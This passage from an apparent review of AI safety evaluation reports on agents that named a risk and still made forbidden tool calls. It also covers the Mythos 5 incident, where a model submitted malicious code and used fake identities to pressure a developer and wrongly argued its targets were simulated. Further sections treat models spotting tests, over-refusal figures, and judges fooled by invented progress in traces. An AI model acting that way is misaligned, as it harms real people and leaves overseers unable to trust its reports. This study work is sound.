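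The researchers also argue that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. When they counted only runs with at least one call, the share of safe runs ranged from 11% to 24% across the six models. This comparison is unfair to Claude because an agent that correctly refuses a request for forbidden data often has no reason to call a tool, so the count leaves out many of Claude's correct decisions.

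Whether Claude is better at telling permitted requests from forbidden ones depends on how it handles the permitted ones. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 runs with permitted requests, while DeepSeek made them in 14% of such runs. That favors Claude, but a model that never used a tool would also make no forbidden calls. The number of permitted tasks each model completed would be more informative.

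A low rate of forbidden tool calls can be misleading, because a model that calls no tools makes no forbidden calls either. When the prompt encouraged DeepSeek to use tools, its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, but its share of runs with no tool calls at all also rose, from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why DeepSeek used tools less when encouraged to use them, but nothing suggests that its judgment had improved.

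### Naming the risk and going ahead

Cartagena and Teixeira then sorted 4,972 unsafe runs by how the model had failed. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, Claude identified the risk in its trace before it made the forbidden call. Those 222 runs are about 15% of all Claude's runs in this part of the study. The figure is approximate because the runs were sorted by a keyword classifier whose reliability nobody checked.

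In one run, Claude recognized that the user was trying to manipulate it into ignoring security rules, and it decided not to comply. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls would determine what the user could see, and it requested four secret credentials. The researchers' controls blocked the requests in that run, but nothing in Claude's trace indicated that it had checked whether such controls existed.

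Claude's safety reasoning in the trace was mostly correct, but it failed at the last step, where Claude treated a safeguard elsewhere as a reason not to apply its own. More reasoning about harm might not help such a model much, because it had already identified the harm.

In 48% of its unsafe runs, by contrast, GPT-5.2 refused or added a disclaimer but still made the forbidden tool call. Sometimes it replaced personal details with placeholders in its answer but passed the real details to a tool. It had apparently learned how a careful answer should look and applied this to the text a user would read.

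Blocking forbidden calls reduced the amount of personal data in the answers of all six models. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls, although the study could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. Blocking calls can therefore make an agent safer without improving its decisions.

### The Mythos 5 incident

A more serious case of this kind occurred in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could solve cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in 10 of which an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst incident, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the developer in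 charge into accepting it. The developer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The tasks were also very hard, and errors in some of the instructions made the intended solution seem off-limits. So we can't tell from the incident how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and in some runs it acted this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

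Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier incident with the same model. Anthropic noted as a mitigating factor that Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first.

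While it worked, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. AISI wanted to know whether this mistake caused the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools, so nothing the models did could reach the internet.

When an agent's record of its work on a long task becomes too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced its misleading descriptions of the maintainers with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainers were outside the authorized targets and that an attack would affect real people. From each version of the summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the situation.

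The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behavior. After about four, it stated more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

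The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Some of the gap may also come from inattention, because a direct question points to the one fact that matters, while the working agent had to notice it in a long technical summary that still contained its plan for the attack.

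### Knowing a fact and obeying an order

The researchers also tested a summary with an added section that explicitly ordered the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find this concerning, but the order also stopped the attack in the other 22, after 16 clarifications had stopped none. Mythos 5 seems to have responded much more readily to a prohibition than to facts from which it could have inferred one. The long-context experiments described earlier showed a similar difference between stated and inferred harm.

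Prohibitions didn't always work either. In the original evaluation, some instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports, citing AISI, that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. An explicit rule is probably much less effective when obeying it means failing the task.

Even the models that stopped in the replays typically did not try to undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

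### Reasoning that follows the action

In the replays, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. They had plenty of room to deliberate, since all of them used their highest reasoning setting except GPT-5.5, which used a slightly lower one.

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and in every example they found, the model was arguing that the maintainer was simulated.

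Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, though the evidence didn't justify this. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned from its tools in 25 replays. It judged that the results counted against a connection to the exercise in 18 replays and supported one in only 1. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training data.

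Mythos 5 considered the possibility of fake tool results in only 9% of these runs, and its arguments concerned the maintainer, not the quality of the simulation. Both findings weigh against the objection that Mythos 5 was right for the wrong reasons because the replays really were simulated.

This matters for any method that relies on the trace, because a model trained to consider harm could satisfy its training by concluding, on poor grounds, that nobody would be harmed. Anyone monitoring the trace might believe that conclusion too. In an earlier incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning had justified it.

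### Why models stopped

AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. It measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model didn't try, AISI looked in its traces for the main reason.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
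| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but the scores mean different things, since GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might go through with it, and the rates for OpenAI's models did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when it ran out of space for its reasoning.

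Considering harm did not reliably prevent it here either. In runs where models attacked, the share of traces that discussed real-world harm ranged from 40% for Mythos 5 to 99% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these models treated side effects as acceptable, and others took a routine message to continue as permission. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have discussed harm without believing any would occur. Its attacks were still outside its assigned task.

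According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two October reports, models also attacked less when they recognized the harm early, but almost never stopped once an attack had begun. If so, the timing of safety reasoning could matter as much as its content. UK AISI had earlier directly tested whether models would continue sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

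### Better training or better test recognition

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also recognized alignment tests far more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the drop in attacks. AISI cannot tell whether the newer models have better values or are just better at spotting a test. Schoen and colleagues had the same difficulty with o3.

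AISI's results also show why statements in the trace are a poor measure of test awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its traces. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but a model can clearly recognize a test without mentioning it in its trace. For o3, the true value of *a* in the earlier calculation could therefore be well above the share of traces that mentioned a test.

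A model that suspects an alignment test has a reason to behave well, so the test may make it look safer than it is. If the model believes its target is simulated, however, it may attack more freely because it thinks nobody real can be hurt, and the test may make it look more dangerous than it is. But the Mythos 5 incident shows that models can mistake a real target for a simulated one and act on that belief. OpenAI has also found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use of models for real work. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators take misconduct seriously even when the model writes that its surroundings are fake.

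eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a separate Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behavior. Both this test and AISI's found a large improvement, but Mythos 5.1's rate in Anthropic's test was about a hundred times higher than the 0.3% in AISI's. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the scenarios and definitions of harm differed. Still, AISI's figure can't be taken as a general measure of how often Mythos 5.1 would do harm.

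## What automated judges reward

Fixed rules can record whether an agent called a forbidden tool, but most of the harmful compliance rates in earlier sections come from automated judges. Comparing these rates before and after safety training is misleading when the training changes the answers in a way that changes how often the judge makes mistakes. If the judge misses a tenth of unsafe answers both before and after training, the reported rates are too low, but a fall in them is still real.

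*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared AI agents with and without access to stored memories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 855 pairs of answers, and a person checked them. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Agent | Unsafe, according to the person | Unsafe, according to the judge | Safe answers the judge wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 9.7% | 13.3% | 4.5% |
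| With memory | 20.7% | 33.6% | 16.5% |

Memory raised the rate of unsafe answers by 11 percentage points according to the human labels and by 20 according to the judge's. The judge overstated the increase because its false-alarm rate on safe answers was nearly four times as high with memory as without it. The same kind of error could also exaggerate a safety gain.

### Where judges agree with people

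Model judges gained much of their credibility from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reported over 80% agreement with human preferences, about the same as agreement between human experts. Recent checks of safety labels often find higher agreement. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), GPT-5.2 and human annotators agreed on 97 of 100 randomly chosen answers. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), automated labels matched a person's on 93 of 100 random answers. The automated judge correctly identified 14 of the 15 harmful answers and labeled no other answer harmful.

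Most randomly chosen answers are easy to label, though. In the same study, the person agreed with only 15 of the judge's labels on 25 answers picked from those it had labeled either as safe or as failures to understand the request. The difference between these two labels is important for tests with encoded or garbled prompts, which some models can't read.

Partial answers are another common source of disagreement. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged whether answers were compliance, refusal or deflection, and two people independently labeled 300 of them. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.95 between the two people but only 0.60 and 0.63 between each of them and the judge. All three agreed almost completely about refusals. Most disagreements were over answers that the judge called deflections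 and the people called compliance, so even a strong 2026 judge undercounted compliance.

People sometimes can't settle the label either. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labeled 240 answers and discussed their disagreements, but still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. These figures are lower than they would be on ordinary data because the sample deliberately included many cases on which judges had disagreed.

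A model trained in safety reasoning may well give more partial answers, since deliberation can lead it to offer general information or a heavily qualified answer instead of a flat refusal. If the judge labels these answers as deflections even when they help with the harmful request, the measured drop in harmful compliance will be larger than the actual drop.

Judge errors matter less when an effect is very large, like the drop on Self Cipher, than when two methods differ by only a few points. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main one on only 85% to 91% of answers to harmful requests, yet the harmful compliance rate of the paper's defense stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% under every judge.

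### Apologies, length and answer order

Researchers can test what judges respond to by changing an answer's style and leaving its content alone. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, did this with 11 judge models from 2023 and 2024. The judges saw two answers to the same prompt and chose the safer one or declared a tie. The test set had 2,303 pairs on misinformation, self-harm and three other subjects.

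For the apology test, the researchers put a sentence of apology and refusal before the full answer. For the length test, a model made the answer longer without changing its meaning. For the order test, they swapped which answer the judge saw first. They also tried adding a fake source and a closing offer of further help.

The two figures cited for the effect of apologies, 98% and 15%, come from different tests. In the first, the judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the share it lost, and it reached 97% or 98% for GPT-4 Turbo (the paper gives both). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites this result as evidence that apologies can "flip" safety preferences by up to 98%. But no preference flipped, because the two answers were equally safe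 and the judge had no earlier preference between them.

The second test compared answers from two different models. The researchers added the apology to every answer from one model and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The largest change was 15 percentage points, again with GPT-4 Turbo. This figure is a better guide to real evaluations, where answers also differ in content.

| Judge | Apology, identical answers | Apology, change in win rate | Order, change in win rate | Length, change in win rate |
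|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | −1 |

For apologies and length, a positive number means the judge favored the altered answer. For order, it means the judge favored the first answer.

Even 15 points probably overstates the problem for most studies of safety reasoning. The experiment added an apology to every answer, but when a safety-trained model apologizes, it usually also refuses. The bias creates a false gain only when the model apologizes and then helps anyway, or when two answers are about equally safe and only one includes an apology.

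Length had little effect in comparisons between different models, and when the content was identical, several judges preferred the shorter version. So reasoning models probably don't get better safety scores just because they explain their refusals at greater length. Answer order had the largest effect on win rates, but researchers can largely cancel it by showing judges each pair in both orders, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did in their other tests.

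The judges matched the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models agreed with people more often but were not consistently harder to mislead with these changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that if most of the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by checking for apologies. That agreement wouldn't carry over to answers from a model that apologizes and complies.

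### Styles that hide unsafe answers

Most of the studies in this report used judges that label one answer at a time. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four such judges on 100 answers, half of them unsafe. A language model rewrote each answer as bullet points, a formal news report or a story. People then labeled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. The table shows the share of unsafe answers that each judge labeled as safe.

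| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Telling the answer as a story raised the number of unsafe answers that HarmBench's judge missed from 6 to 18 out of 50, and the number that WildGuard missed from 1 to 6. With so few answers, the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain.

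Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 harmful requests both before and after safety training, but after training it writes them as stories. At these rates, HarmBench's judge would flag about 26 of the 30 before training and 19 after, so the model would appear safer by 7 percentage points even though its answers were just as harmful.

The measures of discrimination and threshold from earlier sections apply to judges too. ShieldGemma missed more unsafe stories but also flagged fewer safe ones (4%, down from 10%). Its d′ hardly changed (1.28 to 1.23), so the story format mostly made it more lenient. HarmBench's d′ fell from 1.95 to 1.44, which means it also got worse at telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

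Llama Guard 3, the judge that both Wang and colleagues and Pathmanathan and Huang used, handled all three styles well, so a preference for a certain style is a somewhat less likely explanation for their results. But when Eiras and colleagues surrounded unsafe answers with harmless text, it missed 28% of them instead of 4%, and WildGuard missed all of them.

Those additions were deliberate attacks on the judge, but similar text can appear in a model's ordinary answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu-language test about making a deepfake advertisement without permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the answer and cited the ethics discussion as the reason. The same mistake could improve the ratings of a model that has learned to discuss harms before or after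 it complies.

### Harmless answers that count as harmful

Judges also flag harmless answers as harmful, and this too can produce a false safety gain. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It gives 10 harmful answers and 20 evasive ones that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. If safety training turns the 20 evasive answers into clear refusals, the reported harmful compliance rate falls from 30% to 10%, although the true rate stays at 10%.

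*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that such false alarms are common in jailbreak tests. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, and people labeled 6,642 of the resulting answers, all of which an automated StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The paper's introduction gives the total number of labeled answers as 6,442, but its two batches of labels add up to 6,642.

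The researchers next tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so that guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. HarmBench's judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Accuracy also varied by topic. It averaged about 57% over all judges and requests, and rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that judges handled best. Changing a judge's cutoff couldn't have helped much. On Llama's answers, for example, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

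The "coin flip" in the title applies to a difficult set of answers. One judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, so the sample leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. It also can't show how often judges miss harm, because nobody labeled the answers that the first judge had passed as safe. It does show that a flagged answer is weak evidence of a successful attack, at least for these judges and models.

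False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate most when the attack gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the prompt. In the researchers' main example, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after they accounted for false alarms. A defense that appears to beat Best-of-N may therefore have reduced false alarms more than harmful answers.

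Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from a jury of three models whose biases partly offset each other, though apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that when every other judge had mislabeled an answer, the remaining one did far worse than usual, with accuracy as low as 17%. Agreement among the three judges in the InvThink study therefore makes a bias specific to Gemini less likely but doesn't rule out one that all three share.

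### The wording of the judge's instructions

A general-purpose model needs a prompt to act as a judge, and small changes to that prompt can matter as much as switching judges. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm. Some told the judge to assess each claim separately, and others told it to assess the answer as a whole. Some also gave it the role of an expert. Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each version to label the same set of answers, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests.

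DeepSeek V3's harmful compliance rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or role changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points. The gap between the two models was about 10 points under one prompt and 32 under another, so using the same judge prompt for both models doesn't make the size of the gap reliable. DeepSeek V3 still ranked as the least safe model under all 12 prompts. The ranking changed mainly among models with similar rates.

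Most of this instability came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the rate averaged over the six models varied by 39.6 points. For every other kind of harm, it varied by 5.4 points or less. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, enough to account for roughly four-fifths of the variation in the overall average. Zhang's headline figure therefore overstates the problem for subjects like weapons or cybercrime, although a 5-point change could still reverse a close comparison.

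One prompt wording in each group of three was consistently stricter than most of the others, so the wording probably changed the judge's threshold for harm more than its criteria. Without human labels, Zhang couldn't determine which wording was most accurate.

The risk of a false gain is greatest when researchers compare their results with rates from another paper. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies and found that organizations use different judges, attacks, numbers of attempts and reporting rules, which makes safety scores hard to compare. Studies that retrain the baseline and grade it with the same judge and prompt, as Ri and colleagues did, largely avoid this problem.

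### Judges that read the reasoning trace

A judge that sees the trace has more information, but the model being judged wrote some of it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether the trace alone could change a verdict. It used 800 records of AI agents doing tasks on websites, such as booking a hotel, each containing the agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote only the reasoning, and nine judge models then decided whether the agent had completed its task.

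Two kinds of rewriting changed only the style, making the reasoning sound either more confident or more careful. Three others changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems or redefining the task. In one case, an agent had selected the wrong check-in date, and its reasoning was rewritten to say that it had selected the right one. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success, although the record of the agent's actions still showed the mistake.

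Invented progress had the largest effect. It raised GPT-4o's false positive rate, the share of failed tasks it labeled as successes, by 27.3 percentage points, from about 29% to 56%. This is a relative increase of 93.8%, and the paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" also appears to be relative. Confident language typically added 5 to 10 points. Reasoning that only sounded careful and reflective had the smallest effect.

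These judges assessed success on web tasks, not safety, so the size of the effects may not carry over to safety judges. The basic weakness probably carries over, because a safety judge must also decide whether to believe claims in the trace. An agent might write that someone authorized an action or that its target is simulated, as Mythos 5 did about the maintainer it attacked.

Careful-sounding reasoning had only a small effect, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a deliberative tone alone doesn't earn much credit. But a judge of web tasks has no particular reason to reward deliberation. A safety judge instructed to look for consideration of harm might give far more credit for policy language, whatever the agent then does, but the experiment didn't test this.

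Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase in GPT-4o's false positives from 27 to 18 percentage points. Hiding that reasoning removed the problem but made judges miss more genuine successes, up to 13 percentage points more for o4-mini. The researchers suspect that such fixes mainly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

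SARA is more vulnerable than deliberative alignment to reasoning traces that persuade the judge, because deliberative alignment's judge sees the trace only during filtering.

### How users and judges value refusals

People who use chatbots value refusals differently than model judges do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) used 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to their own prompt. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs. The study identified refusals with a classifier that Pasch had built from 3,500 hand-labeled answers for *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025).

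Users preferred refusals on ethical grounds in 8% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 31% and Llama in 27%. The difference is partly because users declared many more ties. The table leaves out ties and shows the share of the remaining comparisons each kind of answer won.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 14% | 38% | 32% |
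| Refusal on technical grounds, such as a lack of current data | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Users and judges agreed closely about ordinary answers and fairly closely about technical refusals. The large gap for ethical refusals suggests that the judges favored something specific to those refusals. It could be the moral language, but ethical and technical refusals also respond to different prompts, and the judges may have given more weight to the harm in the prompts that led to ethical refusals.

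Pasch doesn't claim that either the judges or the users are right. A judge is right to prefer a refusal that the user dislikes when the request is dangerous, but it is favoring over-refusal when the request is harmless. The comparisons don't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so they show a difference in values more clearly than an error. The difference matters for training because a model trained with such judges is rewarded for refusing on ethical grounds. Most models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* already gave ethical reasons for their refusals.

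User satisfaction would be a poor replacement for a safety judge. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people either harmless or malicious motives for a set of requests and collected 3,840 ratings of the answers. People preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious. Their next choice was general information without usable details, which more than halved negative reactions compared with a flat refusal. Nine leading models seldom answered this way unprompted, and six reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued such answers. Training on those scores would push a model away from the kind of partial answer that OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages.

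Evidence from what users do after a refusal is similar but less uniform. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) searched public chat logs for nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Chance partly determines whether a user gets a refusal, so comparing what users did next gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other 6 cases showed no clear effect. All the conversations came from a pool with some sign of risky content, so some users who left may have been people the developer would not have wanted to help.

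### Scoring tone and safety separately

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, many users complained that OpenAI's newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this by scoring tone and safety separately. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including one with a suicidal user and one with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies in total. A model judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures. The table shows three of these measures and the weighted total.

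| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The newer models recognized crises better but gave more questionable advice. Neither empathy nor the weighted total differed significantly, so a single overall score would have hidden both changes. Averaging over a whole conversation could also hide serious failures. In the conversation about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

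If the model had only become more cautious, we would expect it to give less unsafe advice, but it gave more. A change in tone alone doesn't fit the results either. Still, we can't conclude that reasoning caused the improvement in recognizing crises, because the three models differ in many other ways.

Empathy scores stayed level while the other scores moved in opposite directions, so the judge evidently didn't base every score on one overall impression. It could still have rewarded stock phrases about crisis services over an understanding of the user's situation. Keeman and Keeman used their own company's judge and had not yet compared its scores with those of clinical experts.

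## How a study can separate the effects

Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model on examples of safety reasoning, and its reported harmful compliance rate is 18%, against 30.5% for a comparison model. The comparison model had the same starting point, prompts and final answers, but its training examples left out the reasoning. It can still reason, but it has no safety reasoning to imitate. The first model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it may refuse more readily, or the judge may be misreading its new style. To find out which, researchers can vary the reasoning, the requests and the judging separately.

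### Changing the reasoning

Each model should answer every prompt in three conditions: with its usual trace, with an empty trace, and with neutral text of the same length instead. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much writing a trace adds to what the model learned in training. The neutral text tests whether any benefit of the trace comes from its content or only from the extra computation that more text allows.

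Neutral text can fail as a control because some models use it to compute. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler such as a row of numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on mathematics problems from 45% to 51%, without any visible reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar gains in open models. On one addition task, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, where a trace would be. So if neutral text makes a model as safe as its own trace does, the trace's words weren't needed, but the model may still have reasoned without writing the reasoning down. Filler can also confuse a model that has only seen real traces, so researchers should check that the model still answers ordinary questions normally when given filler.

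Exchanging traces between runs tests whether the text of a trace determines whether the model complies. Suppose that, after their own traces, the comparison model complies with 30% of harmful requests and the trained model with 20%. If the comparison model's rate drops to 21% when it continues from the trained model's traces, the text accounts for most of the difference. If the rate stays near 30%, something other than the text must have changed. Exchanges between two runs of the same model on the same prompt work like the resampling experiments described earlier.

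If a trace ends with a decision to refuse, the model only has to copy it, which makes this test too easy. Researchers can cut each trace just before its verdict, though for some requests the first sentence alone already determines whether the model refuses. A model might also ignore a trace that doesn't sound like its own writing, which would make the trace look less important than it is.

### Matching the requests

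To detect a lower refusal threshold, a study needs to pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same disguise. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models this way with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They disguised the prompts by replacing letters with look-alike characters and putting the text in a template that labeled it as encoded. The table shows how often each model refused.

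| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

On disguised harmful prompts alone, all four models look about equally safe. The harmless prompts show that Llama refused everything in this format, while Qwen's refusals still depended on the content. Another experiment tested one model at three successive stages of training. Its refusal rate on disguised harmful prompts fell from 99% to 94%, which would suggest a slight loss of safety if considered alone. However, the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts grew from 20 to 46 percentage points, so over-refusal must have fallen from about 79% to 48%.

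The simple gap between the two refusal rates also depends on the threshold, so researchers should report d′ alongside the gap. Mistral's gap shrank only from 37 to 28 points, which could be due to chance. Its d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.0, but the 2.0 depends on a single refusal of a harmless prompt.

Zhang and colleagues added a condition that placed ordinary text in the same template. The template caused the loss of discrimination in two of the four models, and the altered characters caused it in a third. Without this condition, researchers studying encoded prompts might attribute a model's reaction to the encoding when it was caused by the surrounding instructions.

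Matched prompts don't help if the harmless ones are too easy. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse prompts with an openly protective purpose, such as asking how to prevent a crime. Its harmless prompts used ambiguous, educational or fictional framing and shared keywords with the harmful ones, which produced over-refusal rates of about 18% to 20%. But making a prompt more ambiguous also makes it less clear that a refusal is wrong, so people should agree on the labels before any model answers. Prompts also don't help if the model can't read them. Mistral refused every prompt in a second kind of lettering, harmful or harmless, because it couldn't decode the lettering.

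Researchers can repeat the matched test on cases that are less and less like the training cases, starting with new wording, then new kinds of harm, and finally actions. If the gain disappears as soon as the wording changes, the model has probably learned the form of its training examples. Each step needs more than one test, because it is easy to mistake a harder test for one that is less like the training cases. The gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was zero with look-alike characters but 18 points with the second kind of lettering. A study that used only one of these encodings would have reached a conclusion specific to that encoding.

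### Checking for evaluation awareness

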